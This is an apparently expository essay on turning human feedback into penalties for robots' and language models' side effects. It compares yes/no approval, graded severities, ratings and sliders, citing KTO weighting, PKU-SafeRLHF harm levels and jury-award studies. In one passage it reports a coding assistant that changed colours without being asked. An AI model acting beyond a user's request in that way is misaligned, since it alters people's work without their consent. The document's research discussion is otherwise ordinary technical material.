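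Lenient approval did worse because it gave the agent no information about mild effects. A car trained this way has an incentive to slow down for puddles beside pedestrians but not for other puddles.

The order changed when side effects were unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this only in the box-pushing room, because the car can always avoid splashing by slowing down. They made every path to the goal cross a surface the box would damage. Strict approval then performed worse, since the agent had to choose between kinds of damage that had the same label. Lenient approval performed about the same as before.

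The experiments also included two kinds of feedback in which the person shows the agent what to do. In one, corrections, the person watches the agent carry out its plan, stops it at an unacceptable action and names a better one. Corrections took fewer samples than approval when effects were avoidable. If every action in a state does damage, the person names the least harmful, which gives the agent a comparison of severity that a thumbs-down doesn't. However, someone has to watch the whole time.

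With demonstrations, the person carries out the task herself a few times, and the agent assigns the penalty $k$ wherever its plan differs from what she did. More demonstrations didn't always reduce avoidable damage, but the results were still better than with no feedback. The agent learned nothing about states she hadn't visited, and it got too few examples of harmful actions.

Both methods also assign penalties to harmless actions. If the person steers the robot left around a rug, the agent treats every other move in that cell as unacceptable, including moves that would have kept the rug clean. If she turns left during a demonstration for no particular reason, a robot that planned to go right records a side effect. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, had already reported that different kinds of feedback bias the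 agent in different ways, and the 2022 paper maps where each kind collects its data. Approval of randomly chosen actions covers the grid most evenly, but it is awkward to ask for because the person has to judge single moves in places the robot may never go, without seeing what it is trying to do.

A last comparison suggests that the learned penalties were good enough for one kind of planner but not for another. Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted an existing impact penalty, which subtracts a weighted measure of damage from the task reward. With a damage model learned from exact answers, this method performed poorly at every budget. With a perfect damage model, it performed much better, and sometimes about as well as an agent that knew all the side effects from the start.

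### When the robot can't tell the cells apart

These results all depend on the agent recognising what the person objected to. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the relevant features. The box-pushing robot learned only from whether it was pushing the box, without the surface type, and the car learned only from its speed, without puddles or pedestrians. Both did worse with every kind of feedback.

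This happens because the labels now contradict one another. The forest receives the same input for a push over a rug and a push over bare boards, but the owner rejects one and approves the other, so the forest predicts the average. Suppose 20 per cent of the sampled pushes were on a mild surface and 10 per cent on a severe one. With strict approval, people reject 30 per cent of pushes, and the learned penalty is 3 for every push in the room. With lenient approval, it is 1. Exact penalties don't help either, because the forest averages them to 2.

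A uniform penalty of 3 per push does not help avoid the rug. Going round takes more pushes, so the detour has a higher penalty than the direct route and also takes longer. For the car, the averaging makes fast driving look mildly harmful everywhere, so the best response is to slow down wherever the slack permits, whether or not there is a puddle.

If one state in the agent's model covers several real-world situations, the 2022 paper recommends using the expected penalty, and a planner that accounts for average damage needs that value. An average of yes/no labels is instead $k$ times the share of disapprovals, which mixes up how often an effect occurs with how bad it is.

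This can mislead the robot on a floor with two colours. Suppose it can tell dark cells from light ones, but not what they are made of. All the dark cells are cheap matting, which always takes a mild stain. Sixty per cent of the light cells are good carpet, which takes a severe stain, and the rest are lino, which takes none. The average damage is 5 on a dark cell and 6 on a light one, so the robot should prefer the dark cells. Strict approval gives it penalties of 10 for dark and 6 for light, so it chooses the light cells instead.

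Lenient approval avoids that mistake but makes the opposite one in other cases. If only 20 per cent of the light cells were carpet, their average damage would be 2, compared with 5 for the matting. The lenient penalty would be 2 for the light cells and 0 for the matting, so the robot would choose the matting.

A learned penalty of 3 may therefore mean that the effect occurs in three out of ten cells that look alike, that owners differ in their answers, or that one owner answers inconsistently. If the labels are strict and the surface is hidden, the damage could be anything from trivial to ruinous.

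Inconsistency in the owner's labels restores a little of the missing severity information. The owner in the last section rejects the mild stain 69 per cent of the time and the severe one almost always. If she judges many similar cells, the forest learns penalties of about 6.9 and 10 instead of 10 and 10. That gap is still too small to change the robot's route. It crosses two severe cells, for a total penalty of 20.0, rather than three mild ones, for a total of 20.7. The procedure passes her disapproval rates to the planner without converting them back into severities.

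### The same choice in language models

Developers who train language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data also have to decide how much a disapproval counts. The best-known method for such data is KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It needs only each response to be labeled desirable or undesirable, whereas most methods at the time needed a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt.

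Training starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and adjusts a copy, $\pi_\theta$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the method measures how much more likely the response has become:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It compares $r$ with a reference point, $z_0$, which estimates how far the new model has drifted from the old one in general. Writing $g(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ for the logistic function, the value of a labelled response is

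$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, g(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, g(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and the loss that training minimises is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. Training lowers the loss by making desirable responses more likely than the reference point and undesirable ones less likely.

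The weight $\lambda_U$ serves as $k$. For an undesirable response, the slope of the loss with respect to $r$ is $\lambda_U\,\beta\,g(1-g)$, which is never more than $\lambda_U\beta/4$. The slope depends on the weight and on how likely the model already is to give that response. KTO gives an answer with a clumsy sentence the same weight as one with dangerous medical advice if both get a thumbs-down.

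The name might suggest that the weights reflect how people feel about losses. KTO borrows its form from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In their experiments with gambles, the median person gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. But Ethayarajh and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default, and their advice for changing them concerns the number of examples. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, they recommend

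$$1 \leq \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \leq \frac{3}{2}$$

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

This is a sensible way to stop the larger class from dominating training, but the weight behaves strangely if read as a penalty. If users object twice as often and $\lambda_D$ stays the same, the recommended weight on each objection halves, even though the harm behind each one hasn't changed.

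Ethayarajh and colleagues found the range by experiment, and their results show that the weights matter a good deal. They trained a version of the Zephyr language model on equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1 and varying $\lambda_D$. The scores are percentages.

| Weight on desirable responses, $\lambda_D$ | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
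|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Giving disapproval twice the weight of approval (top row) lowered the reasoning score by 22 points and slightly raised the programming score. Even a weight of 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, lowered the reasoning score by seven points. No single weight is best here, and none of the three tests measures harm. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that giving undesirable examples more total weight may work better for a task like preventing toxic output.

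Later work has mostly continued to balance the classes. For example, *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reweights KTO's loss when its binary data are imbalanced, so that desirable and undesirable samples contribute equally.

Balancing the weights doesn't make the two kinds of label interchangeable, though. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that generate text by diffusion, and tests the effect of removing examples from one class while adjusting the weights to compensate. Removing desirable examples hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones. A larger weight makes the remaining examples count for more, but it can't replace the information in the missing ones. The paper leaves a principled way of choosing class weights to future work.

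*The Verification Horizon* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. It trains a coding assistant on the reactions of senior software engineers who used one in their daily work. Another language model classified each reply from the engineers as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding opening requests, 20.0 per cent of the replies were negative and 3.5 per cent were positive. The training method is a variant of KTO that applies each label to the whole stretch of work the engineer was responding to.

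If the training data kept the mix of nearly six negative replies for each positive one, the 2024 rule would set the weight on negative stretches at 0.12 to 0.18 times the weight on positive ones. *The Verification Horizon* tried 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 instead, and scores rose with each increase on all three benchmarks. Negative stretches evidently needed more weight than the rule allows, but how much more is still unknown, because the test included neither the rule's recommended range nor any weight above 1.

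The weights had a different effect when the same data was used for ordinary imitation training, where a lower weight only makes the model copy a disapproved passage less and never trains it to avoid the passage. With full weight on the disapproved passages, the model averaged 41.8 per cent on three software repair tests. A weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4, but 0.5 lowered it to 35.1, and discarding the passages gave 37.2. Much of the work the engineers disapproved of evidently still contained something worth copying.

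Few of these engineers' objections concerned side effects. Of the negative replies, 56.6 per cent were about errors in carrying out the work, 21.1 per cent about misunderstandings, and 6.3 per cent about actions that went beyond the request. In one of these last cases, the engineer told the assistant to restore colours it had changed without being asked. The labelling records these reasons, but the loss uses only whether the reply was positive or negative, so an unrequested colour change has the same weight as a change that stops a program from running.

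## Turning grades into severities

If the rug's owner can answer "none", "mild" or "severe", she can distinguish a mark she would rather not have from one that ruins the rug. But the robot still has to turn her answer into a numerical penalty.

### A scale with several thresholds

The threshold model extends to grades with little change. The owner still forms a noisy impression of the severity, $s+\varepsilon$, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. Instead of one threshold she has several cut-points, $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_{K-1}$, which divide the scale into $K$ grades. The lowest cut-point is her old disapproval threshold. Counting the grades from 0, she gives grade $k$ with probability

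$$P(\text{grade } k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t_{k+1}-s}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t_k-s}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $t_0=-\infty$ and $t_K=\infty$. Statisticians call the fitting of such a model ordinal regression. It uses only the order of the grades, so it makes no difference whether the computer stores "severe" as 2 or as 50.

Suppose the owner's first cut-point is 4 and her standard deviation is 2, as before, and that she calls a stain severe when her impression exceeds 8. If she judges each stain a hundred times, her answers will be roughly these:

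| Effect | "None" | "Mild" | "Severe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild stain (severity 5) | 31 | 62 | 7 |
| Severe stain (severity 10) | 0 | 16 | 84 |

The designer can infer the severities from the counts alone. For the mild stain, 69 per cent of the answers are "mild" or worse, so the stain lies 0.5 standard deviations above the first cut-point. Seven per cent of the answers are "severe", so the stain lies 1.5 standard deviations below the second cut-point. The cut-points are therefore 2 standard deviations apart. The severe stain is called "severe" 84 per cent of the time, which puts it 1 standard deviation above the second cut-point and 3 above the first.

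The designer needed about 1,100 yes/no answers to estimate the severity of the severe stain to within a quarter of a standard deviation. About 36 answers on this three-grade scale are enough if the designer knows the cut-points, because the owner nearly always objects to the stain but her grade still varies between "mild" and "severe".

Clean deliveries can set the zero, which puts the two stains at 2.5 and 5 standard deviations, as before. Two cut-points can also set the unit. If the designer knows from elsewhere that they are worth 4 and 8 steps, then 2 standard deviations equal 4 steps, and the stains are worth 5 and 10 steps. A single threshold of known value can't set the unit, because $\sigma$ remains unknown.

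Grades also let the designer check the assumption that the owner's answers are equally noisy for every stain. Suppose her answers are twice as noisy for severe stains as for mild ones. She would then call the severe stain "none" 7 per cent of the time, "mild" 24 per cent and "severe" 69 per cent. Those answers imply that the cut-points are 1 standard deviation apart, while her answers about the mild stain imply that they are 2 apart. From this mismatch, the designer can see that the noise differs and allow for it. With yes/no labels, the same owner would object to the severe stain 93 per cent of the time. A designer who assumed equal noise would estimate its severity as 7 instead of 10 and could not detect the mistake from the data.

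### How much each extra grade adds

The Fisher information of a graded answer is a sum over the grades. Writing $a_k=(t_k-s)/\sigma$ for the position of each cut-point relative to the severity, the share of the information in the noisy severity that survives is

$$e = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\left[\varphi(a_k)-\varphi(a_{k+1})\right]^2}{\Phi(a_{k+1})-\Phi(a_k)}$$

A single threshold placed exactly at the severity gives the earlier figure of $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent. With three grades, the best cut-points are the same distance $c$ above and below the severity. The middle grade then contributes nothing, because a slight increase in severity moves as many answers into it as out of it. The two outer grades contribute $2\varphi(c)^2/(1-\Phi(c))$, which reaches its maximum of 0.81 at $c=0.61$. A numerical search gives the values for four and five grades.

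| Grades | Best cut-points, in standard deviations from the severity | Information relative to the noisy severity | Labels needed to estimate severity to within a quarter of a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | about 25 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | about 20 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% | about 18 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% | about 17 |

On these figures, adding a third grade saves five labels in 25, and adding a fifth saves only one. But the table understates the value of grades because it places the cut-points around the severity the designer is trying to find. A real scale has to cover many effects. With cut-points at 4 and 8, a three-grade answer about the mild stain keeps 73 per cent of the information, compared with 58 per cent for a yes or no. For the severe stain, it keeps 44 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a yes or no.

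The calculation also assumes that the noise stays the same however many grades there are. If people hesitate more over a longer list, the advantage of extra grades can disappear. Moving from two grades to five multiplies the information by 1.44, so a 20 per cent rise in the noise's standard deviation cancels the gain. Moving from three to five multiplies it by only 1.14, so a 7 per cent rise is enough.

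Real people's cut-points also aren't known or fixed. They differ from person to person, and each person's drift over time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* relates this drift to "response shift", a term used in research on how patients rate their own health to describe changes in their internal standards.

### The distance between two grades

Many designers skip the model and assign each grade a number, such as the penalties of 0, 5 and 10 in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*. With these penalties, one severe effect counts as being as bad as two mild ones, although the person who gave the grades never agreed to that.

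The numbers the designer assigns to the grades can change the robot's route. Suppose two routes are equally long, and one crosses three mild cells while the other crosses one severe cell. If mild is coded as 5 and severe as 10, the mild route has a penalty of 15 and the severe route a penalty of 10, so the robot causes the severe damage. If severe is coded as 30, or any other number above 15, the robot takes the mild route. Coding severe as 10 or as 30 fits every grade the owner gave, so collecting more grades of single stains and coding them in the same way would not show which number is right.

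Like a thumbs-down, the top grade sets no upper limit on how bad a side effect is, so a ruined carpet and a house fire both count as "severe". Adding a higher grade, such as "catastrophic", only moves this problem to the new grade.

Anchor examples can leave people less room to choose their own cut-points. For instance, the instructions could say that "severe" means at least as bad as breaking a particular glass bowl. If the designer also learns how many steps are as bad as breaking the bowl, that cut-point has a value on the penalty scale. The designer still can't tell from a "severe" grade how much worse than breaking the bowl a given accident is.

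Another remedy is to show earlier cases next to the new one. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built an interface for scoring robot behaviour from 0 to 10. When a teacher scores a new run, the interface displays the most relevant runs she has already scored, and she can correct old scores.

Liu and colleagues also avoid treating the scores as amounts. Their method compares runs in pairs and uses the gap between two scores as a measure of confidence that one run is better. With their settings, the higher-scoring run has a target probability of being better of 94 per cent when the gap is one point and 99 per cent when it is five. In their preference model, those probabilities correspond to differences in total reward of 2.8 and 4.6. If the model fits each pair separately, a gap five times as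 wide therefore produces a difference only 1.6 times as large. This protects the robot from careless scoring, but there is no particular reason to think the formula gives the right spacing between levels of damage.

When several people give grades, the designer can estimate cut-points for each of them, provided they judge some of the same effects. Suppose one owner calls the mild stain severe 7 per cent of the time and another does so half the time. If both find it equally bad and have a standard deviation of 2, the first owner's cut-point for "severe" is at 8 and the second's is at 5, so the second owner's "severe" should count for less. The designer has to assume that they find the stain equally bad, because he can't tell from grades or yes/no labels whether they do.

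### Learning from ratings of whole runs

Rating-based reinforcement learning estimates cut-points as part of training. In the method that White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose, a person watches a clip of one or two seconds and places it in one of $n$ classes, such as "bad", "medium" and "good". A neural network predicts the reward of every step in the clip, and the method adds these up and rescales the totals so that the worst clip in the data has a value $G$ of 0 and the best a value of 1. Boundaries $B_0=0, B_1, \dots, B_n=1$ divide this range into classes. The predicted probability that the person chooses class $i$ is

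$$Q_i(G) = \frac{e^{-\kappa (G-B_i)(G-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-\kappa (G-B_j)(G-B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when $G$ lies between a class's two boundaries, so the class containing $G$ gets the highest probability. The constant $\kappa$ controls how consistent the person's choices are assumed to be. The loss for each clip is $-\log Q_i$, where $i$ is the class the person chose, and training lowers the sum over all clips.

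The method sets the boundaries according to how often the person uses each class. If she calls five clips out of ten bad, three medium and two good, it sorts the clips by predicted value and puts the first boundary midway between the fifth and sixth, and the second midway between the eighth and ninth. If these boundaries are 0.5 and 0.8 and $\kappa=30$, a clip with a value of 0.6 has an 88 per cent probability of being called medium. A harsher rater would have a higher first boundary.

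White and colleagues found that both too few and too many classes can hurt learning. One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot using every number of classes from two to eight, three times each, and the robot learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The researchers suggest that a long scale is hard to use consistently because the classes no longer have a clear meaning. Inconsistent rating can't be the whole explanation, because with simulated ratings, which are perfectly consistent, more classes helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one. The training method itself seems sensitive to the number of classes and where their boundaries fall.

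They also ran a user study with 20 people, who each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips. The participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding. However, the rating scale had two classes, so the study is evidence for judging one clip at a time, not for using finer grades.

The loss pulls every clip in a class towards the middle of that class, which is a bigger problem for severity. A chipped cup and a ruined carpet that are both rated "bad" end up with nearly the same value. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't try to distinguish clips within a class, and that very uneven class sizes can harm learning. The second limitation matters here because severe side effects should be rare.

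The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, published in January 2026 and known as R4, drops the boundaries. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and compares the ranks with the person's classes. Suppose the owner puts a delivery with a severe stain in class 0, one with a mild stain in class 1 and a clean one in class 2, but the model ranks the severe delivery above the mild one. Two of the three ranks are then wrong by 1, and the loss is the mean squared error:

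$$\frac{(1-0)^2 + (0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Ordinary ranks change in whole-number jumps, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses a smooth approximation.

The paper proves that a reward function minimises this loss if and only if it puts the classes in the right order, assuming that the ratings contain no errors and that the model can represent the person's true reward function. The grades therefore don't determine how much worse one class is than another. For example, penalties of 0, 5 and 10 put the three deliveries in the right order, as do penalties of 0, 5 and 30, so both have a loss of zero.

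Rating whole deliveries can partly reveal the spacing between severities, because one delivery can contain several stains. Suppose all the routes are equally long and damage adds up. If the owner puts a delivery with two mild stains in a better class than one with a single severe stain, the severe stain must be more than twice as bad as a mild one. If she puts a delivery with three mild stains in a worse class than the one with the severe stain, the severe stain must be less than three times as bad. If a mild stain has severity 5, the severe one is therefore between 10 and 15. A designer who wants the spacing should ask about combinations of damage as well as single stains.

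Eight people tested R4 by rating clips of a simulated robot arm, a hopping robot or both. Each person chose how many classes to use and could extend the scale if they saw a clip worse than any before. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. Robots trained with R4 on 100 ratings per person did better than those trained with the older rating-based method. For example, the hopping robot's final return averaged 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. According to the paper, raw ratings should not be compared across people, because one person may give a 3 to a clip that another would give a 7.

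The participants were told what counted as better and worse, such as that several hops in a row are better than one, so their agreement about order partly reflects those instructions. The study also measured how well the robots moved, not how much damage they did. In the experiments with simulated feedback, R4 starts by dividing poor behaviour into fine classes, then merges them into one "low quality" class as the robot improves. This is sensible for learning a task, but a designer who wants severities should keep the bad classes separate.

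Grades for whole runs can also capture damage that builds up. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that does mild damage if it dirties up to 25 per cent of a rug and severe damage if it dirties more. The severity depends on how much of the rug the robot dirties over the whole run, so a separate penalty for each state and action can't express the rule.

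Their solution is a finite-state controller, a small machine with a handful of internal states called nodes. It reads the run one step at a time, as features such as "fast" or "puddle with pedestrians", and moves between nodes so that the current node summarises what has happened so far. At the end of the run it predicts "none", "mild" or "severe". The controller learns from graded runs which moves and predictions are most likely. After learning from 75 graded runs in the box-pushing room, a controller with eight nodes classified 91 per cent of 305 new runs correctly, while one with four nodes classified 67 per cent correctly.

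Srivastava and colleagues use a planner with a separate limit on how often each grade may occur, so they do not have to choose a ratio between mild and severe. The planner also limits how much task reward the robot may give up. In the main tests, both damage limits were zero. A box-pushing robot that ignored side effects caused severe damage in about 95 per cent of runs. With an allowed loss of 20 per cent of the task value, the planner avoided all damage in 10,000 simulated runs, but it found no solution when the allowed loss was 15 per cent.

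But when both limits are zero, the robot must avoid mild and severe effects alike, so strict yes/no labels would have set the same goal. The grades matter when the robot can't avoid every side effect. Someone then has to decide which limit to relax and by how much, which again requires judging how many mild effects are as bad as one severe effect. The controller also assigns one grade to each run, usually that of its worst effect, so a run with one severe stain gets the same grade as a run with one severe stain and ten mild ones.

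### Graded harm in language models

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has the largest collection of severity grades discussed here. Its dataset contains 265,000 pairs of mostly harmful questions and language models' answers, and each unsafe pair has a severity level of minor, moderate or severe. The levels depend on how far the harm spreads and who would have to deal with it. People can recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm needs a professional or government response, and severe harm usually affects whole groups and needs national or international resources.

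The guidelines give anchor examples for each of 19 types of harm. The privacy examples range from revealing a friend's contact details, to disclosing sensitive records such as health data, to leaking millions of records. These examples make grading easier, but the levels are still very broad. Moderate harm to public health includes selling expired food and can include a few deaths. The guidelines rate advice to beat up a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor harm, on the grounds that the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. Under the guidelines, two answers at the same level can still differ in safety.

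*PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the version published a year later, reports that 72.5 per cent of the unsafe pairs are moderate, 13.5 per cent minor and 14 per cent severe. Most of the variation in harm may therefore be among the pairs graded moderate, which the labels don't distinguish from one another.

Groups of human judges, from crowdworkers to the researchers themselves, agreed with each other 84 to 88 per cent of the time. Ji and colleagues don't report a separate figure for severity. If these figures described severity, they would be less impressive than they look, because two people picking levels at random in the proportions above would agree 56 per cent of the time. The annotators also saw a label suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 before choosing their own, so their judgements weren't independent.

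A classifier trained on the levels was 85 per cent accurate overall but identified only 64 per cent of the severe cases and 47 per cent of the minor ones. Penalties based on its output would therefore be wrong for more than a third of the severe answers.

The same researchers do not use the levels when they train a model to avoid harm. Their cost model, which supplies the penalty, learns from yes/no labels of harmfulness and from comparisons between pairs of answers. Its scores still followed a separate set of human safety grades quite closely, so comparisons can recover some of the order of severity without grades.

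*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises cost models trained on comparisons because they have to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. It instead trains a cost model on safe/unsafe labels and uses the prediction as the score. This sets the zero point, but the score doesn't measure severity, since a model can label a rude joke and a bomb recipe unsafe with equal confidence.

*CourtGuard* (2026), a system that judges safety against a written policy, re-examined the dataset's safe/unsafe labels under stricter rules. Some labels flipped, mostly in borderline cases where an answer gave harm-related facts in a neutral tone. The paper attributes the flips to the difference in rules rather than to random error. In the threshold model, this corresponds to a shift in the lowest cut-point with no change in the answers.

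OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses its own scale, on which another model grades harm as negligible, low, moderate or high. Each grade combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, so "high" covers both a remote chance of disaster and a strong chance of moderate harm. A designer can't recover the severity from the grade without knowing the probability. The scale still works for comparing models, which is the paper's purpose. On malicious requests, the new training method produced fewer answers graded high and more graded low, and a reader can call this an improvement without deciding how many low-harm answers are as bad as one high-harm answer.

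### Asking for the penalty itself

Research on American juries suggests that people would find it much harder to name a number than to give a grade, although asking for a number would be simpler. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked 899 people eligible for jury service in Texas to judge cases in which a company's product had injured someone. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely it deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages in dollars.

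The researchers combined the answers into simulated juries of twelve. Across the cases, the verdicts of two such juries had a correlation of nearly 0.9 for outrage and punishment, but only about 0.4 for dollar awards. The participants largely agreed on which companies had behaved worst but not on how much money to award. In a later study of more than 500 mock juries, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) found that deliberation raised dollar awards and made them even less predictable.

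Their explanation is that a dollar scale has no top and no reference amount, so each person invents a unit. Suppose one owner asks for penalties of 5 and 10 for the mild and the severe stain, and another asks for 500 and 1,000. They agree that the severe stain is twice as bad, but the averages are 252.5 and 505, which depend almost entirely on the second owner's choice of unit. The disagreement disappears if both owners start from a reference stain with a stated penalty of 5, or if the designer divides each owner's answers by that owner's answer for the reference stain.

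In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein returned to the jury data and found that differences between the cases accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in dollar awards. When they replaced each person's amounts with that person's ranking of the cases, the share rose to about half. The amounts therefore contained a good deal of information about the order of the cases, which people's different units had hidden.

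A designer should therefore not accept a single stated penalty as accurate. It is safer to have each person judge several effects against a reference case and to use the answers as grades or ratios. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the simulated person who states exact penalties always gives the correct number in the correct unit, so those results are a best case. The jury studies suggest that real owners would be much less accurate.

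## Yes/no or graded: what the experiments found and when a grade is worth asking for

In theory, a third grade makes answers about a severe stain far more informative, as long as people don't become much less consistent when they have more options. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how consistent people are in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*.

Ninety crowdworkers each watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers judged each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order. The workers weren't told this, and three robotics experts who watched the clips in a pilot didn't notice the repetition.

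| Type of answer | Agreement between first and second viewing | Agreement if people answered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are less consistent than yes/no answers, but that the difference disappears if scores within two points of each other count as agreement. Two points is a generous margin on an 11-point scale, but the last column suggests that agreement on scores still exceeded chance by at least as much as agreement on yes/no answers did. That column is calculated as if people used every answer equally often. Raters actually favour some answers, so the true chance figures are probably higher.

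The yes/no result also shows that people are inconsistent in the way the threshold model requires. If every clip were equally hard to judge, 76.3 per cent agreement would mean that a rater gives her usual answer about 86 per cent of the time. A typical clip would then be about 1.1 standard deviations from her threshold.

But some of the inconsistency was drift. Between the two halves, 74 of the 90 workers shifted their average answer by more than 5 per cent of the scale, with 48 becoming more generous and 26 harsher. When each person's answers were tested separately, 15 of the 45 yes/no raters and 27 of the 45 scorers showed a statistically significant change. A designer who treats all of the inconsistency as random error will miss these changes in standards.

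On average, a yes/no rater's answers differed significantly from those of 58 per cent of the other yes/no raters, while a scorer's answers differed significantly from those of 84 per cent of the other scorers. This doesn't prove that scorers disagree more, because a difference in strictness can show up when there are eleven possible answers but be missed when there are only two.

Yu and colleagues then checked how well the answers matched the quantities that three learning methods are meant to extract from feedback: the advantage for COACH, a normalised action value for TAMER, and the ranking of actions for policy shaping. Scores and yes/no answers did not differ significantly in how well they matched any of these. The study used rank correlations, which can't show whether the distances between scores are meaningful. Sessions with scores took 34 seconds longer on average, at 29 minutes 56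 seconds compared with 29 minutes 22 seconds for yes/no answers.

### Turning scores into weighted labels

Raw scores don't suit a method like TAMER, which works badly unless some feedback is negative. Yu and colleagues therefore built a filter, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), that sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and weights each score.

STEADY splits a person's first 20 scores at their average into a positive group above it and a negative group below it. It then puts each new score in whichever group makes the two more different. It measures this difference by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. If the new score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' means, STEADY also swaps the lowest positive score with the highest negative one to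 reduce the overlap.

The weight depends on two shares of the score's own group. $M$ is the share that lies between the two groups' means, and $D$ is the share that lies between the group's own mean and the new score:

$$c = 1 \pm M + D$$

The sign is plus if the score is on the side of its group's mean away from the other group, and minus if it is on the side toward the other group. The learner receives $+c$ for a positive score and $-c$ for a negative one.

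Suppose an owner's positive scores are normally distributed with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and her negative scores average 3. A 9 then gets a weight of 1.75 and a 7 gets 0.75, but a 6 gets 0.91, even though it is closer to the negative scores. This looks like a sign error in the printed formula, since its stated purpose is to give less weight to scores closer to the negative group.

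To test the filter, the researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran every agent ten times on the real robot. Possible returns ranged from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scores filtered by STEADY had an average return 4.22 higher than agents trained on yes/no answers and 5.12 higher than agents trained on raw scores with five subtracted. Raw scores therefore did slightly worse than yes/no answers. Two simpler ways of converting scores to yes/no, splitting them at five or at the person's recent average, also did much worse than STEADY.

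The extra detail in the scores was useful only after careful processing, and the yes/no answers weren't processed comparably. STEADY's weights are enough for choosing the next move towards a button, but they don't recover severity. They never exceed 2, because $M$ and $D$ are shares of one distribution, so the penalty for a ruined carpet can't be larger than 2 however bad the damage is.

### What a slider adds to a comparison

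A slider can do more for severity, because it asks how much better one outcome is than another. In the method of Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, a person watches two robot paths, $P$ and $Q$, and moves a slider between −1 (strongly prefers $Q$) and 1 (strongly prefers $P$). If she could only choose between them, choosing $P$ would establish an inequality, $r(P) \geq r(Q)$, where $r$ is the total reward of a path. A slider position $u$ short of either end establishes an equality:

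$$r(P)-r(Q)=u\,\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the difference in reward at which she pushes the slider all the way. For larger differences the slider stays at its maximum, so her answer again gives only an inequality. In the full model $\beta=\alpha\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two available paths and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $\delta$ that she already regards as a strong preference. The robot starts without either value and estimates both along with her preferences.

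Suppose the rug's owner compares a clean delivery with an equally long one that leaves a mild stain, and then with one that leaves a severe stain. If $\beta$ is 12.5, she puts the slider at 0.4 for the mild stain and at 0.8 for the severe one. The robot can then infer that the severe stain is twice as bad, a ratio that single grades could not provide. It doesn't need to know $\beta$, because $\beta$ cancels out. But if $\beta$ is 8, she puts the slider at the end for the severe stain and at 0.625 for the mild one, and the robot learns only that the severe stain is at least 1.6 times as bad.

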